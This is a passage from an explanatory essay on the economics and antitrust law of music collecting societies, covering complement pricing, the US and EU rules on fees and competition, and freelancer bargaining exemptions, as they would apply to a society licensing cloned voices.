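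Suppose two people each own half of a song, and a customer needs permission from both. If the owners charge p₁ and p₂, the total price is P = p₁ + p₂, and a fraction 1 − P of customers buy. The first owner chooses p₁ to maximize their income, p₁ × (1 − p₁ − p₂), which gives p₁ = (1 − p₂) / 2. The second owner does the same, so each charges 1/3. The total price is then 2/3, and only a third of customers buy.

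If the two owners set one price together, they maximize P × (1 − P) and charge 1/2. Half of the customers now buy, and the owners' combined income rises from 2/9 to 1/4, so customers and owners both gain. When one owner raises a price, the other loses sales too, and the owners take that loss into account only if they set the price together.

Now suppose two people own different songs and customers are equally happy with either. Each owner undercuts the other until the price reaches 0. If they agree on a joint price, they again choose 1/2, and half of the customers stop buying.

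| | Price when sellers compete or price separately | Joint price |
|---|---|---|
| Customer needs both (complements) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Customer needs either (perfect substitutes) | 0 | 1/2 |

The total price rises further with more complements. If n sellers each own something the customer needs, their prices total n / (n + 1). Four sellers charge a total of 4/5, and only a fifth of customers buy. Economists call this the Cournot complements problem.

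Even for complements, owners who set prices jointly charge the monopoly price of 1/2, so there is still a case for a rate court. If a court capped the price at 1/4, three quarters of customers would buy, and the owners would still earn 3/16.

### The dispute over newer societies

Global Music Rights (GMR) began operating in 2013 and signed famous songwriters, including Bruce Springsteen and Bruno Mars, most of whom came from ASCAP or BMI. *Comments of the Radio Music License Committee and Motion Picture Association*, which gives the view of most commercial radio stations and the big film studios, says GMR attracted these writers by promising fees that no rate court could reduce.

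A Top 40 station has to play what is in the charts, and finding out who owns the rights to a new song can take months. The station also broadcasts advertisements and sports events with music it didn't choose. Because playing even one unlicensed song could be very expensive, the station buys GMR's license as well as the others, which makes the societies' licenses complements.

RMLC and MPA add that ASCAP and BMI didn't cut their fees when songs moved to GMR, and then cited GMR's higher fees as a reason to raise their own. The U.S. Copyright Office received similar complaints from other customers and summarized them for Congress in November 2025. Local television stations said a fourth society had left them with the same coverage "only at greater expense". The National Restaurant Association said newer societies asked for fees similar to those of the established ones while offering much smaller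 catalogs. Many breweries told their trade association they had stopped offering music because of the fees and the threat of lawsuits.

The Office didn't endorse these complaints and noted that antitrust law was generally outside its inquiry. But it had warned in 2015 that regulating some societies more strictly than others could create "opportunities for regulatory arbitrage". DIMA, the trade group for streaming services, says in its *Comments of the Digital Media Association* that such arbitrage is central to the new societies' business. It still supports blanket licenses, as long as they come with suitable regulation.

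ASCAP's chief executive said licensees want more regulation "because they want to pay songwriters less", according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP, BMI, GMR, and SESAC have their say*. ASCAP argues that total fees have risen largely because users now pay the true market value for some rights, and because there is more music to license. BMI and SESAC say that a business can stick to songs from one or two societies, or subscribe to a background music service that has already cleared the rights to all its music. SESAC cited a study it commissioned, which found that US law exempts nearly 70 percent of restaurants and over 90 percent of bars from paying for music in broadcasts. GMR says it won't enforce its rights in any song missing from the list on its website.

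These replies are more convincing for a bar with a playlist than for a radio station. The music publishers are right that new societies compete for songwriters, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a society that promises songwriters more money has to get it from customers. RMLC and MPA, however, exaggerate when they say that SESAC faces none of the constraints on ASCAP and BMI. SESAC agreed to binding arbitration of its radio rates in 2015, when it settled an antitrust suit brought by RMLC.

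The US Copyright Royalty Judges, a public body, also set some rates for societies outside the decrees. Under their rules, college radio stations not affiliated with NPR will pay $213 each in 2027 for songs from SESAC and GMR, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

The two newest societies, AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, face accusations of deception as well as high prices. In December 2025 Representative Scott Fitzgerald asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate both (Complete Music Update, *US collecting societies AllTrack and Pro Music Rights “feign legitimacy” says congressman*, 2025). Pro Music Rights called the letter "politically motivated" and said it was considering legal action (Music Business Worldwide, *Pro Music Rights says it’s ‘exploring legal action’*). AllTrack (2026) announced in June that it had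 met with Fitzgerald's office to discuss how societies could be more transparent.

A society for voices would also start without a consent decree, but it probably could not charge like GMR because a video app can do without any particular narrator. That reasoning would not apply to a society that signed the 50 most famous singers.

### Substitutes, complements and voices

Narrators who compete for one audiobook are substitutes. A live narrator won't work for nothing, since a ten-hour book takes days to record. A clone can read another book at almost no cost to its owner, so competition between clones could push fees much closer to zero. Narrators therefore have a strong reason to want a joint price, which publishers have an equally strong reason to call a cartel. Competition from invented voices would limit how high the joint price could go.

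Some uses need permission from more than one person. If a producer wants to reunite the two singers of a famous duet, each can hold out for more money, and a joint price might be better for everyone. Voice conversion can also need permission from two people, the performer and the person whose voice is cloned. But most clones involve only one person, so voices largely avoid the split ownership that makes song rights complements.

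A large training set has features of both. Before training starts, most speakers are substitutes for one another. A speaker of a rare dialect is harder to replace, and a model meant to cover forty dialects needs at least one speaker of each.

This can reverse after training. Suppose a court decided that a developer had needed everyone's permission, and 100 speakers refused to let it keep using the model. If removing a voice required retraining, each speaker could block the whole product. The formula gives a total price of 100/101 when they bargain separately, which only about one customer in 100 would pay. A joint license would be cheaper for the developer and earn the speakers more. This threat is remote in the United States, where most speakers have no clear claim over training, but it is a reason for developers to get permission before they train.

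### Katz and the natural monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the street again to lay its own pipes. Defenders of collecting societies often say that licensing and monitoring performances work the same way. If they are right, a government should allow one society and regulate its prices.

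Katz (2005), in *The Potential Demise of Another Natural Monopoly*, challenges this explanation. In a sequel with the same main title, Katz (2006) argues that digital technology further weakens the case for collective management by lowering many of the costs that used to justify it.

The argument looks stronger when the society's jobs are considered separately. A large group can search for unlicensed uses more cheaply than each member could alone, but several competing sellers could hire the same monitoring company and list their terms in one database without having to charge the same price.

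The European Commission's competition officials cited Katz's articles, and the British societies responded to them. Page, who was then research director of the alliance that ran two of those societies and so had an obvious interest, objected that the theory got "lost" in the practical world of licensing. Towse and Handke, in *Regulating Copyright Collecting Societies*, also doubt that technology will fundamentally change the tendency toward natural monopoly for certain copyrights. They point out that societies often also act as trade unions and a form of social insurance, especially for small creators, and that it isn't clear which of these functions would survive competition.

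The best evidence against Katz comes from *Music Licensing for Non-Interactive Services*, which found only a handful of cases in which music owners had competed on price, even though technology had transformed how people listen. Streaming services still get their rights largely through some kind of collective license.

This weakens Katz's argument but does not refute it, because blanket licenses themselves discourage price competition. A station that has paid one flat fee covering every song saves nothing by licensing one of those songs directly, however low the price. When the blanket fee falls with each direct license, some customers do deal directly with publishers. DMX, which supplied background music to shops, signed direct licenses with hundreds of publishers, and in 2012 a federal appeals court upheld blanket-license rates that gave DMX credit for them.

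Cloned voices fit Katz's argument better than songs do. A cloning service could easily use its logs to charge a different price for each voice, and performers on Narrativ already set their own prices. A society that licenses replicas therefore looks far from a natural monopoly. A natural monopoly is more plausible in finding unlicensed clones.

### European competition law

The European Union regulates collecting societies through general competition law and a directive specific to them. Kretschmer's *Access and Reward in the Information Society* explains that competition law may treat a society as a price-fixing cartel and also as a company abusing its dominant position. European law on dominance goes further than American law, because a dominant company can break it just by charging too much.

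It is hard to tell when a collective's fees are too high. In the 1980s, French nightclub owners complained that SACEM, the French songwriters' society, charged them several times what clubs paid elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Tournier* (1989) that fees appreciably higher than those in other member states suggest an abuse, and that the society must then justify the difference. SACEM couldn't do so just by citing its high running costs, because a lack of competition might have caused them.

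The Court refined this test in 2017, after Latvia's competition authority fined AKKA/LAA, the local society, for charging shops two to three times what shops paid in Estonia and Lithuania. The Court said the authority could compare Latvia's rates with those in a few similar countries if it chose the countries objectively and adjusted for differences in purchasing power. The gap in rates had to be significant and persistent, but the Court set no fixed percentage.

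The first collective society for voices would have no similar society's rates to compare with its own. GEMA's 30 percent rate for music generators already raises this problem, because STIM, the obvious comparison, doesn't publish its percentages.

Other cases deal with how a society measures use. In *Kanal 5* (2008), the Court let STIM charge television channels a share of revenue that depended on how much music they broadcast. But it said this could be an abuse if another method would identify the music more precisely without a disproportionate rise in costs. The Court applied the same reasoning in 2020 to SABAM, a Belgian society that had only three fee levels for music festivals. A festival paid a third of the fee, two thirds or all of it, depending on how much of the music came from SABAM's catalog.

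These rulings would make a flat fee hard to defend when a cloning service keeps exact logs. If only 4 percent of the speech the service generates uses members' voices, a society that charges for all of it risks an antitrust challenge.

The 2014 directive on collective management also regulates the relationship between a society and its members. Members can choose which rights to hand over and for which countries, and they must give documented consent for each right or category. They can withdraw some or all of their rights with no more than six months' notice. Fees must be reasonable in relation to the value of the use and of the society's service. As a rule, societies must pay out within nine months of the end of the financial year, and publish an annual report on their income, costs and deductions.

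European songwriters can therefore take back only their online rights, which the American rate courts refused to allow. This protects choice but complicates licensing. Even before the directive, large publishers had moved much of their online catalog out of the national societies, so streaming services had to get licenses from several bodies where one might have been enough.

The directive covers copyright and related rights, such as performers' rights in their recordings. A general right in one's voice might fall outside it unless lawmakers extended the rules.

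### Freelancers who bargain together

Unions also set prices for people who compete with each other. American law allows this through the labor exemption, which rests mainly on the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932. The exemption clearly protects employees. But many voice actors are freelancers who record at home for a different client each week, and antitrust law generally treats freelancers as small businesses.

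In the 1980s, lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., for $20 to $30 an hour jointly refused new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the pay was low and the cause was sympathetic. Narrators who jointly refused to license their voices to an app for less than a cent a word would take a similar risk.

Some freelancers have done better in antitrust cases. In 1968 the Supreme Court let the musicians' union set minimum prices for bandleaders who weren't employees, because they could otherwise undercut the union's members. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out an antitrust case against jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a dispute over pay. The jockeys were independent contractors, but the court cared more about whether they were selling their labor or a product.

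Licensing a voice clone doesn't fit neatly as either selling labor or renting out an asset. A narrator who spends three days reading a book is selling labor. When she licenses a clone to read the same book, she does no work on it, so the deal looks more like renting out an asset. She could answer that the clone replaces her labor, much as the cheap bandleader replaced union musicians. No court seems to have settled whether such a license counts as labor.

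In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a policy statement that the labor exemption can protect independent contractors. The vote was three to two, and Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, became chairman later that month. The statement also doesn't bind the courts, and an app could still sue the narrators itself.

The European Commission's 2022 guidelines are more generous to freelancers but may have the same gap for clones. They cover "solo self-employed" people, who have no employment contract and rely mainly on their own labor. These people can bargain collectively over working conditions if their situation is comparable to that of workers, for example because they earn at least half of their work income from one client, work side by side with its employees, or work through a digital labor platform. The Commission also won't act against collective agreements with a client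 that has at least ten staff or an annual turnover above €2 million, since freelancers have little bargaining power against such companies.

A narrator who records for a large audiobook publisher would probably qualify. But the guidelines exclude people whose business is only exploiting assets, such as renting out an apartment, and a publisher could argue that this exclusion covers a narrator who only licenses a clone.

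In the United States, the Protect Working Musicians Act would have let small independent musicians jointly negotiate with large streaming services and jointly refuse to license their music to them. Members of Congress introduced it in 2021 and again in 2023, when they extended it to negotiations with developers of generative AI. Neither version became law. Both concerned music, so narrators would need a broader bill.

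The case for an exemption is strongest where buyers are powerful. The example with Q = 1 − P assumes many small customers who either accept the price or don't buy. If only five developers buy training recordings from thousands of speakers, the developers can pay almost nothing, and joint bargaining might raise the speakers' pay without reducing the number of recordings sold. A small charity that needs a narrator for one video has no such power, so an exemption that also covered bargaining with the charity would be harder to justify.

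### Safeguards and their costs

A society could combine several of the protections that courts and lawmakers have tried, but each takes something away:

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive membership | A society that customers can't avoid | Popular narrators can leave or undercut it |
| License for anyone who asks | Shutting out a customer | Members' right to refuse |
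| Rate court or arbitrator | Excessive fees | Time and money, for a rough estimate of the market price |
| Members set their own prices | Price-fixing by the society | Protection from undercutting |
| Enforcement only | Nearly all antitrust risk | Joint bargaining over fees |
| One society instead of several | Stacked fees for complements | Choice for narrators and customers |
| Exemption for small freelancers | Lawsuits against narrators who bargain jointly | Some of the customers' protection from cartels |

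Non-exclusive membership is close to essential, because the decision in *BMI v. CBS* relied heavily on the availability of direct deals. These deals have to be possible in practice, so the society should give customers a way to contact each narrator and lower its fee for customers who license some voices directly.

The duty to license needs the most rewriting. A voice society could promise to offer every customer the same terms while letting each member refuse any use, but members could use this freedom to organize a boycott. If 5,000 narrators all prohibited one app the day the society asked it for a higher fee, a court would be right to suspect a boycott. The society should therefore not advise members whom to refuse or tell them what other members have chosen.

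An arbitrator could set rates more cheaply than a federal court. In one version, each side proposes a figure and the arbitrator must pick one, which discourages extreme demands. Arbitration would still be too expensive for an app that pays $10,000 a year in license fees, so small customers would need a published price list, perhaps based on the rates the arbitrator set for larger ones.

Congress could also write an exemption, as it has for some copyright owners, who can appoint a common agent to negotiate with public broadcasters despite the antitrust laws. But exemptions can outlast the conditions that justified them. The Sports Broadcasting Act of 1961 lets NFL teams sell their television rights together. In June 2026, a House committee was still examining whether the league had applied it too broadly (Washington Examiner, *NFL faces scrutiny at antitrust hearing over rising costs for watching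 games*, 2026). An exemption for narrators could apply only to bargaining with large companies and expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.
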